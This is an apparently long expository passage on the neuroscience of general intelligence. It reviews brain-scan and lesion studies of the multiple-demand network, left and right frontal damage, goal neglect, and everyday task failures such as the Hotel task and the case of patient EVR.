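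It is less clear whether the brain areas active across demanding tasks form a single network. In Ladwig's experiment, demanding tasks involved three networks, and activity was often strongest near the borders between them. The dorsal attention network passed the statistical test for involvement in all eight tasks, the frontoparietal network in five, and the cingulo-opercular network in four. A different map of the networks divided the frontoparietal network into two parts, one of which passed the test in all eight tasks.

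Ladwig and colleagues suggest that neighbouring networks could exchange information at their borders, so activity there would fit the coordination view. They also consider more mundane explanations. The separate patches may do different jobs, or the patchwork may be a by-product of how the cortex expanded during evolution. Some of the activity at the borders could also come from signals spilling over between neighbouring networks in the scan. The researchers found the same patchwork in six people from another project, but they haven't yet repeated the border result in higher-resolution scans.

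### Neurons, regions or the whole network

The multiple-demand (MD) network could be general because its specialised neurons or regions together cover everything, just as a hospital's specialists can together treat almost any illness. Or the same neurons might do different work from one task to the next.

Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois (2024), in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, concluded that the MD network consists largely of small, specialised groups of neurons packed closely together. They compared three pairs of tasks: choosing a response versus withholding one, remembering an object's location versus its shape, and pressing buttons in response to faces versus speaking in response to sounds. In every region that these tasks activated, they could tell apart the two tasks in at least one pair.

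The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports because it assumes that a truly general region would look the same during every task. A region that holds whatever the current task requires has to hold different things during different tasks, so Duncan's account also predicts that researchers will be able to tell the tasks apart by the region's activity.

A better test is whether the brain reuses the same places. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, had 32 people find either the highest of four tones or the shortest of four lines, then press a button according to one of two rules. The same two rules applied to tones and lines. From activity in the MD network, a program identified the rule 58 per cent of the time for lines and 57 per cent for tones. The researchers then took the tenth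 of the network that contributed most to each result. The two tenths overlapped by 33 per cent, compared with 27 per cent expected by chance. That suggests some of the same tissue serves both senses, but the difference is small.

They also trained the program on the rules for lines and tested it on the rules for tones, and the reverse, but it did no better than guessing. The network encoded the same rule differently depending on whether the volunteers were looking or listening. The method seems sound, since in the motor cortex a program trained on finger presses in one task could recognise them in the other.

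The network seems to be general in that it responds to many kinds of task, encodes their details and probably reuses some of the same tissue for more than one of them. So far there is no sign of an abstract code that the senses share, which counts against the idea that a core translates every problem into one common language. The lack of a shared code doesn't rule out a single procedure, because a procedure can work on information in different formats.

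Recordings from monkeys give stronger evidence about whether individual neurons are general. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that many neurons in the frontal and parietal lobes respond to different things depending on what the animal is doing. These neurons are therefore probably at least somewhat general, though the experiments use far fewer kinds of task than people can do.

The network's regions are also somewhat specialised. Assem and colleagues found that some areas near the front of the brain responded relatively more to reasoning, some upper frontal areas to memory, and some upper parietal areas to arithmetic. For a given task, the pattern of stronger and weaker areas had a correlation above 0.98 between two separate groups of people, while the patterns for different tasks had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6. These preferences are therefore consistent but modest, and all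 27 areas still responded in all three comparisons.

The three executive functions that Miyake's team separated show a similar mixture of shared and distinct brain activity. In scans reported by Shashidhara and colleagues, updating memory, switching tasks and suppressing responses produced partly overlapping activity in the MD core. Each task also activated different regions just outside the core, and its activity within the core was shifted towards those regions. Someone could therefore be somewhat better at switching tasks than at suppressing responses, even though both depend heavily on the same network.

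These results count against a domain-general core if it has to be one uniform mechanism. They fit better with several general mechanisms that work closely together and have somewhat different strengths, as process overlap theory would also predict. Defenders of the core view could accept this with little change to their view if the parts can't support general intelligence separately, but scans can't show whether they can.

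### Effort or intelligence

Hard tasks require people to organise several steps, but they also take more effort, usually take longer and lead to more mistakes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that if we knew only that a region responds to many difficult tasks, its activity might reflect just effort or the monitoring of errors. The region could be active whenever people work hard without helping them do the task.

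The decoding experiments are the best answer to this. The two button rules differed only in which button went with which position, so there is little reason to think one took more effort than the other, yet the network's activity distinguished them. Effort alone also wouldn't explain why the network held the wrong information when people made mistakes. General arousal is even less likely, because a patch of language cortex surrounded by active regions can stay quiet during a hard memory task.

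But a region can encode a rule and also respond to effort. Programs that identify the rule from brain activity are right 58 per cent of the time, which leaves much of that activity unexplained. The rise in activity that defines the network could still come partly from effort, even if the finer pattern carries information about the task.

Another problem is that few of these tasks require much fluid intelligence. Remembering eight digits is demanding, but nobody has to work out how to do it. The researchers explain the rules beforehand, and in Jackson's experiment the volunteers trained for two hours before the scan. Fedorenko and colleagues say only that the network "plausibly" lets people solve new problems, and their evidence supports little more than that.

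A brain scan cannot show that people need the domain-general network. The network might only check results that other regions could produce without it. To rule that out, researchers have to test whether people who have lost part of the network can still solve new problems.

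## What brain damage shows about general intelligence

Some people with frontal damage keep a normal IQ, which seems to conflict with the idea that the frontal parts of the MD network are necessary for general intelligence. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* cites studies of such patients, who did well on the Wechsler scale, a widely used intelligence test. But the scale includes questions on vocabulary and general knowledge, which people can answer from what they learned before the injury. In 1995 Duncan and two colleagues gave patients both the Wechsler scale and Cattell's Culture Fair test, a set of unfamiliar puzzles about shapes. Three patients with frontal damage did much worse on the puzzles than on the Wechsler scale, while five patients with damage elsewhere did not.

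Eight patients are too few to show which part of the frontal lobes matters, or whether the parietal part of the network matters too. Later studies of hundreds of people with strokes, tumours and head wounds have reached different conclusions about where damage reduces fluid intelligence or g.

### Damage to the multiple-demand network

In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others reported on 80 patients with damage to the cortex. Patients with more damage inside the MD network had lost more fluid intelligence, while damage outside it did not predict a loss. But language regions lie beside MD regions in the frontal lobe, so a single stroke often damages both. The patients might therefore have done badly because they could no longer talk themselves through the puzzles. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues returned to the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system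 supports fluid intelligence* (2018) to separate the two explanations.

Few people take an intelligence test shortly before a stroke, so the researchers had to estimate what each patient had lost. They predicted each patient's earlier score from age and performance on a word-reading test, which mostly reflects knowledge learned long ago. Then they compared this with the patient's current scores on Cattell's test and on a test of finding the odd one out among sets of letters. If a man's predicted score is 34, his actual score is 28, and predictions for healthy people are typically off by 4, his loss is (34 − 28) / 4 = 1.5 units.

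To measure the damage, they used scans of healthy volunteers. For each cubic millimetre of the brain, a map of the MD network showed what proportion of 63 people had more activity there during the harder version of a spatial memory task. The language map came from 220 people who read sentences and lists of made-up words. The researchers multiplied the volume of damage at each point by the proportion on the map, and added up the results. If a stroke destroys 10 cubic centimetres where 60 per cent of volunteers showed MD activity, and 20 where only 5 per cent did, the MD-weighted damage is

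(10 × 0.60) + (20 × 0.05) = 7 cubic centimetres

Damage therefore gets more weight where it is more likely to have hit the network. This is a sensible precaution because the network's position varies so much from person to person.

Patients with more MD-weighted damage tended to have lost more fluid intelligence (the correlation between damage and change was −0.30), while language-weighted damage had almost no correlation with the change (0.04). The pattern reversed for verbal fluency, which the researchers measured by asking patients for as many words as possible beginning with F, A and S. After they adjusted the fluency scores for fluid intelligence, language-weighted damage had a correlation of −0.28 with fluency, and MD-weighted damage had no significant relationship with it. This is a double dissociation between the two networks, though it appears across a group of patients rather than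 in a contrasting pair.

A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences in loss. The true effect is probably larger, because the method used to predict patients' earlier scores accounts for only about half of the differences among healthy people, so some of the apparent losses are prediction errors.

The size of the damage is harder to rule out as the real cause, because larger frontal lesions usually destroy more of the MD network. Woolgar and colleagues reply that size alone can't be the explanation, since the size of lesions in the occipital and temporal lobes did not predict a loss. But the size of lesions within the frontal lobes might still explain the result. Among the 44 patients with frontal damage, the 2018 correlation was only −0.26 and barely significant. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* adds that in the 2010 analysis, the relationship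 in these patients was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for frontal damage outside the network.

### Reasoning without language

Woolgar's team excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, so their results can't show what happens to reasoning when language fails almost completely. But the team cites several studies in which people with severe aphasia were still capable of many forms of complex thought.

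Some older studies found that people with aphasia did worse on Raven's puzzles, and others found that they did not. Bad scores are hard to interpret because a stroke that destroys language regions may also destroy the MD regions next to them. Good scores are much more informative, because if even a few people can solve new problems with hardly any language, then an adult doesn't need language to solve them.

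Brain scans of healthy people support this. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* describes an experiment in which the language network hardly responded while volunteers solved logic problems. The MD network responded when they had to work out a rule or find the odd one out in a grid of patterns. But when they had to deduce whether a conclusion followed, a different set of frontal and parietal regions became active. If the MD network is the core, it is odd that deduction, such a basic form of reasoning, doesn't seem to engage it.

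The patients with aphasia are also a problem for Carruthers's proposal that language combines the results of different modules into a single thought. As Woolgar's team accept, language could still have helped build the abilities these patients retain during childhood. Someone who loses language at 60 has already had decades of conversation and schooling.

### Damage to the right frontal lobe

*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, published in December 2022 by Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues at a London hospital, reports the most important contrary result. They compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on 12 of Raven's puzzles. Only patients with frontal damage did clearly worse than healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worst. Of that group, 43 per cent scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average,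 compared with 22 per cent of the left frontal group.

The researchers had brain scans for 176 of the patients. The 153 with some damage to the MD network did not score significantly worse than the 23 with none. The proportion of a patient's lesion that lay inside the network didn't help predict scores either, after the researchers allowed for age and estimated ability before the damage.

Cipolotti's team also used a new method to find the regions that did matter. The usual method analyses one point in the brain at a time, so it can wrongly implicate a region that just lies next to an important one. The team instead modelled the brain as a network of small cubes with links between neighbours. Each link had one weight for how often lesions damaged both cubes, and another for how badly the affected patients had done on the puzzles. Keeping the two weights in separate layers allowed the model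 to distinguish regions that matter for the task from regions that are just often damaged together. In a test with simulated deficits, it located the responsible regions better than the usual method. With the real scores, it identified mainly the middle and lower parts of the right frontal lobe, with a weak contribution from the right parietal lobe.

The same group extended the work to other kinds of reasoning. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients and gave many of them two new tests. In the analogy test, people saw a set of coloured numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule. In the deduction test, they read two statements and decided whether a third followed. Some of these questions had no definite answer. For example, if Asha is taller than Ben and also taller than Carla,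 Ben may or may not be taller than Carla.

| Average score | Healthy people | Damage outside the frontal lobes | Left frontal damage | Right frontal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's puzzles, out of 12 (2022 study) | 8.7 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Analogies, % correct | 79 | 77 | 73 | 63 |
| Deduction, % correct | 83 | 79 | 76 | 68 |
| Deduction with no definite answer, % correct | 76 | 71 | 66 | 48 |

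On the questions with no definite answer, patients with right frontal damage did no better than chance, though there were only six such questions. The deduction test is entirely verbal, so these patients' difficulties can't be limited to pictures and shapes. The new model linked performance on all three tests to similar right frontal regions.

The function of those regions is less clear. In the 2022 study, right and left frontal patients differed most on three puzzles that required them to see how a pattern progressed, and the researchers suggested that the right frontal lobe is especially important for this. But in the analogy test, the two groups differed on questions about the odd one out and did not differ significantly on progressions. Mole and colleagues now suggest that the right frontal lobe keeps several new pieces of information active at once. This could explain both sets of results,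 but they proposed it after seeing the data.

The patients also took two tests that showed the opposite pattern. Those with left frontal damage did worse than those with right frontal damage at producing words beginning with S and at the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The Stroop test also activates the MD network in healthy people. Woolgar's results suggest that the difference in fluency may come from damage to language regions. The Stroop result is harder for defenders of a core to explain. If a single mechanism handled both the Stroop test and reasoning, left frontal damage shouldn't mainly affect the Stroop test while right frontal damage mainly affects reasoning.

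The right-sided result is not entirely secure. *Reasoning by analogy requires the left frontal pole* (2016) linked problems with analogies to damage near the front of the left frontal lobe, although it included only 27 patients with frontal damage, and several frontal areas were damaged in too few of them to assess. An earlier study from Cipolotti's group, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018), found lower fluid intelligence in patients with frontal damage but no difference between left and right. Of the 181 patients who took Raven's test in the 2025 study, 116 had also taken part in the 2022 study. The 65 new patients showed the same pattern, with average scores of 5.6 for right frontal damage and 7.3 for left, but only 24 of them had frontal damage.

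### Why the studies disagree

The comparison between patients with and without MD damage was a weak test. With only 23 patients in one group, it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one and a half puzzles out of 12, and the difference between frontal patients and healthy people was just 1.6 puzzles. The comparison also grouped patients who had slight damage to the network with patients who had lost a large part of it.

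The measure of damage has a more serious flaw. Cipolotti's team divided the volume of MD damage by the total volume of the lesion. Suppose Tom has a lesion of 2 cubic centimetres, all of it inside the network, and Maria has a lesion of 60, half of it inside. Tom's figure is 100 per cent and Maria's is 50 per cent, although Maria has lost 15 times as much of the network. Woolgar's measure would rate Maria's damage as far greater. If test scores depend on how much of the network a person has left, the percentage could easily fail to predict them even if the network were essential.

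But this flaw doesn't explain why the two teams disagree about the parietal lobes. In 2010, Woolgar's team found a strong correlation, −0.65, between the volume of MD damage and fluid intelligence in patients with parietal damage. Cipolotti's team tried to repeat this and found only −0.06. Neither figure is reliable. Woolgar's team had nine patients with parietal damage, and a correlation from so few people can easily be much stronger than the true one. Cipolotti's team had about 20, so their result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4. That range includes the −0.30 that Woolgar's team found across all their patients.

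Using only 12 puzzles makes scores less precise, which could hide a modest effect of MD damage. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the same 12 puzzles were enough to show a clear effect of right frontal damage. Both teams excluded people with obvious aphasia, so that exclusion doesn't explain the conflict. But Cipolotti's team also excluded anyone who did badly at naming objects or who had neglect, a failure to notice things on one side that often follows damage to the right parietal lobe. The team may therefore have left out some of the patients with the most severe parietal damage.

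Woolgar's patients had also lived with their injuries for at least two years, while Cipolotti's were tested about eight months after theirs on average. Most of Cipolotti's frontal patients had tumours, which can grow slowly enough for other regions to take over some of the damaged area's functions. The researchers had found earlier that the cause of the damage made little difference to scores on such tests, so this is probably a minor factor.

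A direct reply from Woolgar's side would have to use more patients and separate the effect of MD damage from that of lesion size. The closest so far is *The Role of the Multiple-Demand System in Fluid Intelligence and Selective Attention* (2024), a doctoral thesis that Woolgar helped to supervise. It measured damage to seven brain networks and to the connections within them in 174 patients. The frontoparietal network, which closely matches the MD network, was the most important for fluid intelligence, and damage to it predicted a loss even after allowing for damage to the other six. But even with twice as many patients, the thesis couldn't separate this effect from that of total lesion size.

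The two sides may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Cipolotti's team examined the parts of the MD network separately, damage to one part near the back of the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. Their evidence is therefore compatible with the network contributing, but not with all its parts being equally important. If there is a core for reasoning, it may be smaller than the MD network and lie mostly on the right side of the brain.

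### The left hemisphere and its connections

Studies of g mostly point to the left hemisphere instead. Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) linked low g to damage in left frontal and parietal regions and the fibres between them. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012) calculated g from the Wechsler scale for 182 American veterans of the Vietnam War with penetrating head injuries, and compared patients with and without damage at each point in the brain. Low scores again went with damage to frontal and parietal cortex on the left, and to the white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect distant regions. But Cipolotti's team point out that such injuries can also tear fibres throughout the brain, and the analysis did not model this damage.

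Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues (2020) studied 402 patients in *Multivariate lesion-behavior mapping of general cognitive ability and its psychometric constituents*. In their data, g was statistically indistinguishable from working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. The critical damage was in white matter deep beneath the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes, where several bundles converge. One of these is the arcuate fasciculus, which runs between the frontal lobe and regions further back. They used their map to predict g in another 101 people who had recently had strokes, and the predictions correlated at 0.42 with the actual scores. That is a modest result, explaining about 18 per cent of the variation in scores, but few lesion maps of intelligence have been tested on new patients.

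The difference between left and right probably comes partly from the choice of tests. Suppose damage on the left lowers Peter's score by 10 points on every test that needs language, and damage on the right lowers Ruth's by 10 points on every abstract puzzle. If eight of ten tests need language and the other two are abstract puzzles, Peter's average falls by 8 points and Ruth's by 2, so a map based on patients like them would place general intelligence on the left. If the only tests were Raven's puzzles, which are abstract, Peter's average would stay the same and Ruth's would fall by 10 points, so the map would place it on the right.

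Real results show the same effect within fluid intelligence. In *The left frontal lobe is critical for the AH4 fluid intelligence test*, Mole, Foley and colleagues (2021) found that the left frontal lobe was critical for a verbal test of fluid intelligence, whereas Cipolotti's team had found the right frontal lobe more important for Raven's. If both tests measured one ability that depended on one region, the same region should matter most for both, whether they use words or pictures.

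But a surplus of verbal tests doesn't fully explain why low g goes with damage on the left. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 473 patients' scores on 23 tests, about half of them verbal and half visual. Many of the patients had taken part in the earlier American work. The analysis statistically split the scores into g and separate abilities, such as language and visuospatial skill. Low g again went with damage on the left, especially where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, while poor language went with damage in partly different areas. The researchers say their study can't explain why low g goes with damage on the left. People may talk themselves through visual tests too, and almost any test requires them to understand the instructions.

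Two patients who both did poorly on visuospatial tests illustrate the split. One had damage on the right side of the brain, average g and a specific visuospatial problem. The other had damage on the left and low g, but no visuospatial problem beyond what low g would predict. The second patient still struggled with visuospatial tests, and that ability was "intact" only after the researchers subtracted the effect of g, so the two cases are not a double dissociation.

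Sozer and colleagues also estimated which connections each lesion had cut by laying the lesion over a map of fibres in healthy brains. Low g was associated with widespread disconnections in the left hemisphere, most strongly between the frontal and temporal lobes, between the temporal and parietal lobes, and between the two hemispheres further back. These disconnections and the lesion map both come from the same outline of the damage. *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network* (Jiang, Bruss and colleagues, 2023) similarly linked damage to the connections of the left MD network with problems in cognitive control.

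### How the three positions fare

Some of the losses are broad, as the core view predicts. MD damage predicts worse performance on both shape and letter puzzles, and right frontal damage impairs Raven's puzzles, analogies and verbal deduction. These tests have little in common except that people have to work out unfamiliar relationships, so the broad losses are good evidence that the tests share some mechanism. They are much weaker evidence that the same mechanism is necessary for arithmetic, planning a journey or learning a trade.

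But no lesion in these studies removed general ability and left everything else intact. Nobody has found a part of the brain whose loss stops all reasoning in the way that losing certain transistors stopped every game on the simulated chip. Even in the right frontal group, more than half of the patients scored within 1.5 standard deviations of the healthy average on Raven's puzzles.

Defenders of a core can reply that it has parts on both sides of the brain, and that all of Cipolotti's patients had damage on only one side. A patient with a damaged right frontal lobe would keep the left half of the network, just as people who lose a whole hemisphere early in life keep the half in the remaining hemisphere. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test, because strokes and tumours rarely destroy the network on both sides and nothing else, and a person with that much damage might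 be unable to take the tests. The reply also doesn't explain why damage on the right is so much worse for reasoning than similar damage on the left.

The specialised-parts view predicts that brain damage will impair some abilities and spare others, and the patients clearly show this pattern. Language can fail while reasoning survives, and left and right frontal damage affect different tests. However, right frontal damage affects both analogies and deduction. Nobody found an entirely separate region for each, as they might have if each had its own narrow module, so at least one of the specialised parts seems to be fairly general.

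General losses can also occur without a general part. Thomson's sampling theory predicts them because a large lesion destroys many small processes, and every test uses some of those. A graded decline would favour a core if it depended on how much of one network is missing, or Thomson's theory if it depended on how much of the brain is missing. Studies of fluid intelligence have not yet shown which it depends on.

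The link between g and deep white matter fits the coordination view better than the other two views, and Bowren and colleagues confirmed their map in new patients. However, cutting a core's connections would also stop it from doing its job, so the link doesn't rule out a core. A small injury where many bundles converge could also disable several specialised systems at once. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find patients with an undamaged MD network and severed connections elsewhere, and test whether they could still solve new problems.

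On present evidence, the most plausible account is that general intelligence depends on a small number of fairly general mechanisms, which are unevenly divided between the hemispheres and rely on long connections. This is close to process overlap theory and to what the brain scans suggested, but it leaves out part of what people need to pursue goals. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss of fluid intelligence predicts problems on several standard laboratory tests but not on a task closer to everyday life, and that some patients with high test scores cannot manage that task.

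## Whether general intelligence and goal-directed behaviour come apart

The woman who is moving for her new job could fail in ways that have little to do with how clever she is. She could fail to start acting, and never ring a removal firm. She could fail to hold a goal, and spend the week packing books when she meant to ring one. She could order her subgoals badly, and book the van before she has signed the lease. Or she could value outcomes badly, and do everything promptly and in the right order for a flat that she will clearly hate.

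If generality and agency are one mechanism, brain damage that disrupts goal-directed behaviour should also lower fluid intelligence, and people who keep their fluid intelligence should still be able to manage their own lives. Of the abilities involved in agency, holding a goal fits this prediction best.

### Knowing a rule and not following it

Some people with frontal lobe damage can explain what they are supposed to do but fail to do it. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say that he must raise his hand without raising it. The psychologist Alan Baddeley gave another patient scissors and string and asked him not to cut yet. He started cutting at once and carried on while agreeing that he had been told not to.

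Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, found a way to produce this error in healthy people. Thirteen pairs of letters or numbers flash up on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds. People are told at the start to watch the left or the right, and they have to read out the letters on that side and ignore the numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears for 0.2 seconds. A plus means watch the right from then on, and a minus means watch the left. So if someone starts on the left and sees a plus, and the next letters are F on the left and R on the right, they should read out R.

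Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could state the rule correctly before and after those trials. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call this failure to follow a known rule goal neglect. The researchers then asked everyone to repeat the rule, and after each trial they asked half of them which sign they had seen and whether they had responded correctly. Seven of the 15 began to follow the rule. People who had followed it once rarely failed again, so the difficulty seems to lie in getting a new rule to govern behaviour in the first place.

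People with lower fluid intelligence were more likely to show goal neglect. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on Cattell's test failed, and nobody who scored more than one above average did. But few people scored at either extreme, and the overall correlation was a modest 0.38. It was 0.54 in a second group of 41 people in their sixties. In that group, neglect had almost no correlation with vocabulary (0.05), so it has little to do with what people learned long ago.

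Five of seven patients with frontal head injuries also neglected the sign, compared with one in six of the healthy adults. But the results from these seven patients don't show that a loss of fluid intelligence caused the neglect, because the patient with the highest score on Cattell's test, 97, neglected the sign, while the two who didn't neglect it scored 96 and 94.

Duncan and Baddeley have a plausible explanation for why puzzle scores would predict this error. The missing figure in a puzzle may need the right shape, length and shading. Nobody lists these requirements for the test-taker, so she has to notice each one and satisfy them all. The sign in the letter task is likewise one requirement among several, and it comes last in the instructions.

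They tested whether the number of requirements matters by having 38 adults also press a key whenever a dot appeared. People who heard the dot rule before the letter task missed an average of 3.2 dots in the first block of trials, while those who heard it afterwards missed 6.6. The correlation between missed dots and errors on Cattell's test rose from 0.12 to 0.64. These figures are rough because each group had only about 19 people. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* describes Duncan's later version of the idea, in which people turn instructions into a mental model of the task. The model has limited room, so when there are many rules, some are lost or get too little weight.

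The MD network probably contributes to this. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* notes that activity in its regions builds up as people receive new instructions. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people learned either two or four new rules but only had to use one at a time. With four rules, they missed more targets, and the network responded less strongly to the relevant pictures.

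So solving new problems and acting on a new rule seem to share a mechanism, as Ruthenis would expect of a planner that takes a goal as an input. But a trial of the letter task lasts less than seven seconds, and the experimenter sets the goal. AI models can also state a rule and then break it, though perhaps for other reasons. None of this shows that the same mechanism keeps someone working towards a goal for an afternoon or a year.

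### What a loss of fluid intelligence explains

Neuropsychologists have many tests of executive function. If a single mechanism underlies them all, people who do badly on these tests after frontal damage should do no worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. Roca, Parr and colleagues tested this prediction in 44 patients with frontal damage in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*.

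In the Wisconsin card sorting test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told which is correct. Once they work it out, the rule changes and they have to find the new one. The patients made 12.9 errors on average and healthy people made 8.0. The patients also scored 13 points lower on Cattell's test. Across both groups, every three extra points on Cattell's test went with roughly one fewer error, so the 13-point gap would account for about four of the patients' five extra errors. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

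The patients' lower scores on verbal fluency and on a gambling test were also no longer significant after this adjustment. The fluency result is shaky, because frontal patients in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* remained much worse at fluency, and slower on the Stroop test, after the same kind of adjustment. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency does not reduce to fluid intelligence. Damage to language regions can impair fluency, so card sorting is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

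Five other tests gave a different result in the 21 patients who took them. Fluid intelligence did not fully explain the patients' difficulty with explaining proverbs, noticing when someone in a story had been tactless, holding back a tap on the table, or finishing a sentence with an irrelevant word. The fifth was the Hotel task, which is the closest to ordinary work. People have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as making up bills and sorting coins. There isn't time to finish any of them, so the best plan is to spend three minutes on each. The score is the total departure from that plan. Someone who spends the whole 15 minutes on the bills is 12 minutes over on one job and 3 minutes under on each of the other four:

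12 + (4 × 3) = 24 minutes

The patients were out by nearly 10 minutes on average, and healthy people by a little over 5.

The split between the two kinds of test also appears in people without brain lesions. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 people with schizophrenia and 14 healthy people. General ability explained the patients' difficulty with card sorting and fluency but not with the Hotel task, where scores barely correlated with general ability (0.05). The groups were small, and the study measured general ability mainly with memory and copying tests, which measure fluid intelligence less well than unfamiliar puzzles do.

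### Failing at simple errands

The Hotel task descends from one that Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). They studied three people with frontal injuries who did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two of them also did well on various other tests of frontal function. Yet one of the three, known as AP, was so often late and so disorganised in daily life after his accident that he never returned to his previous level of work. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues call this pattern "Mesulam's mystery", after the neurologist Marsel Mesulam.

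In one of Shallice and Burgess's tests, the three patients had 15 minutes to divide between six easy tasks, with a few rules about the order. In the other, they had a list of errands to run on a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. All three had severe difficulties with both tests and typically spent too long on one thing.

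Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation. They thought the patients could form an intention but could not recall it later unless something in front of them prompted it. A man doing errands, for example, may set off with the right plan but stay too long in the bakery because nothing there reminds him to leave. This differs from goal neglect, in which a rule never guides behaviour, even when a sign on the screen prompts it.

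These patients' intelligence scores may have been misleading, because the Wechsler scale rewards old knowledge. Duncan and Baddeley, working with Burgess, gave both the Wechsler scale and Cattell's test to three patients of this sort:

| Patient | Wechsler IQ | Cattell's Culture Fair IQ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 87 |
| B | 130 | 109 |
| C | 128 | 99 |

The average gap is 30 points, so these patients' intelligence was not intact. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that this explanation remains controversial, because a study led by Daniel Tranel found no link between frontal damage and low scores on the Wechsler scale's own matrix puzzles.

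But even if the explanation is right about the scores, it doesn't explain why the patients struggle with errands. Patient C has average fluid intelligence and patient B is above average. Half the population scores below 100, and most of them can buy a loaf of bread and a postcard in one trip. If people like B and C can't, they must have lost something besides fluid intelligence.

### Naturalistic tasks and the site of damage

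Smith and colleagues, including Duncan, looked for that missing ability in 32 patients with damage to various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. Everyone took Cattell's test and a shorter version of the Hotel task, with three jobs in nine minutes and a clock that faced away from them. They also read 12 short stories about everyday situations and chose the best of three answers to questions about what people felt or should do.

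A third test measured how well people break away from something that has absorbed them. They judged either pictures or words, and a small change in a blue square told them when to switch. The switch came after either four or 12 trials of the same kind. Healthy people were no slower to switch after the longer run, but the patients took about two-thirds of a second longer.

The patients averaged 96 on Cattell's test and the healthy people 107. The published averages and correlations give a rough idea of how much those 11 points could explain:

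| Measure | Patients | Healthy people | Share of the gap that fluid intelligence explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel task, total departure from the best plan | 335 seconds | 158 seconds | about 25% |
| Story questions, wrong answers | 17% | 12% | about 20% |
| Story questions, time to answer | 10.5 seconds | 7.0 seconds | about 30% |
| Extra time to switch after a long run | 0.66 seconds | 0 seconds | about 5% |

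All four gaps remained statistically significant after the adjustment. A single puzzle test measures fluid intelligence imperfectly, so fluid intelligence probably explains somewhat more of each gap than estimated. But even if it explained twice as much, at least 40 per cent of every gap would remain. Among the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, however, the difference in wrong answers to the story questions disappeared.

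Damage to the MD network predicted lower scores on Cattell's test, with a correlation of −0.53, or −0.39 without nine patients who had taken part in Woolgar's earlier work. It did not significantly predict problems with any of the naturalistic tasks. The network may well contribute to such tasks, though, because the correlations between MD damage and poor performance on the Hotel task and the stories were 0.23 to 0.28, and with only 32 patients the true figures could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.5.

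Damage to the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people let their minds wander or imagine a scene, had almost no correlation with any of the scores. Smith and colleagues had suspected that this network was involved too, because it might keep track of the wider situation while someone works on one part of it. In the new study, the six patients with the worst of the problems that fluid intelligence didn't explain had damage scattered over both hemispheres, whereas Roca and colleagues had linked such problems to damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

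The patients' difficulties were also largely unrelated to one another. Only one of the ten correlations between the measures was significant. A person who couldn't divide time between jobs in a hotel was not much more likely than anyone else to misjudge the stories. Smith and colleagues conclude that these tasks combine many processes rather than depending on a special mechanism for managing complex behaviour, so damage in many places can impair performance on them.

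That conclusion counts against a single mechanism for agency, as well as one for both generality and agency. It is more convincing because Duncan, the leading advocate of the MD network, helped to reach it. Ordering subgoals within a puzzle seems to depend heavily on that network, but ordering them over a morning of errands depends on much more of the brain.

### Valuing outcomes

A person who can organise an afternoon well may also choose badly what to do with it. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation destroyed cortex on the underside and lower inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. He then put his savings into a business with a man others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised.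 His wife divorced him. He remarried against his family's advice, and that marriage lasted about two years.

EVR also struggled with small decisions. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating and driving past each one to see how busy it was, and still not decide. Yet his measured intelligence was so far above average that people thought he was malingering. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In Roca's patients, scores on that test track fluid intelligence fairly closely, so EVR had probably kept much of his fluid intelligence as well as his old knowledge.

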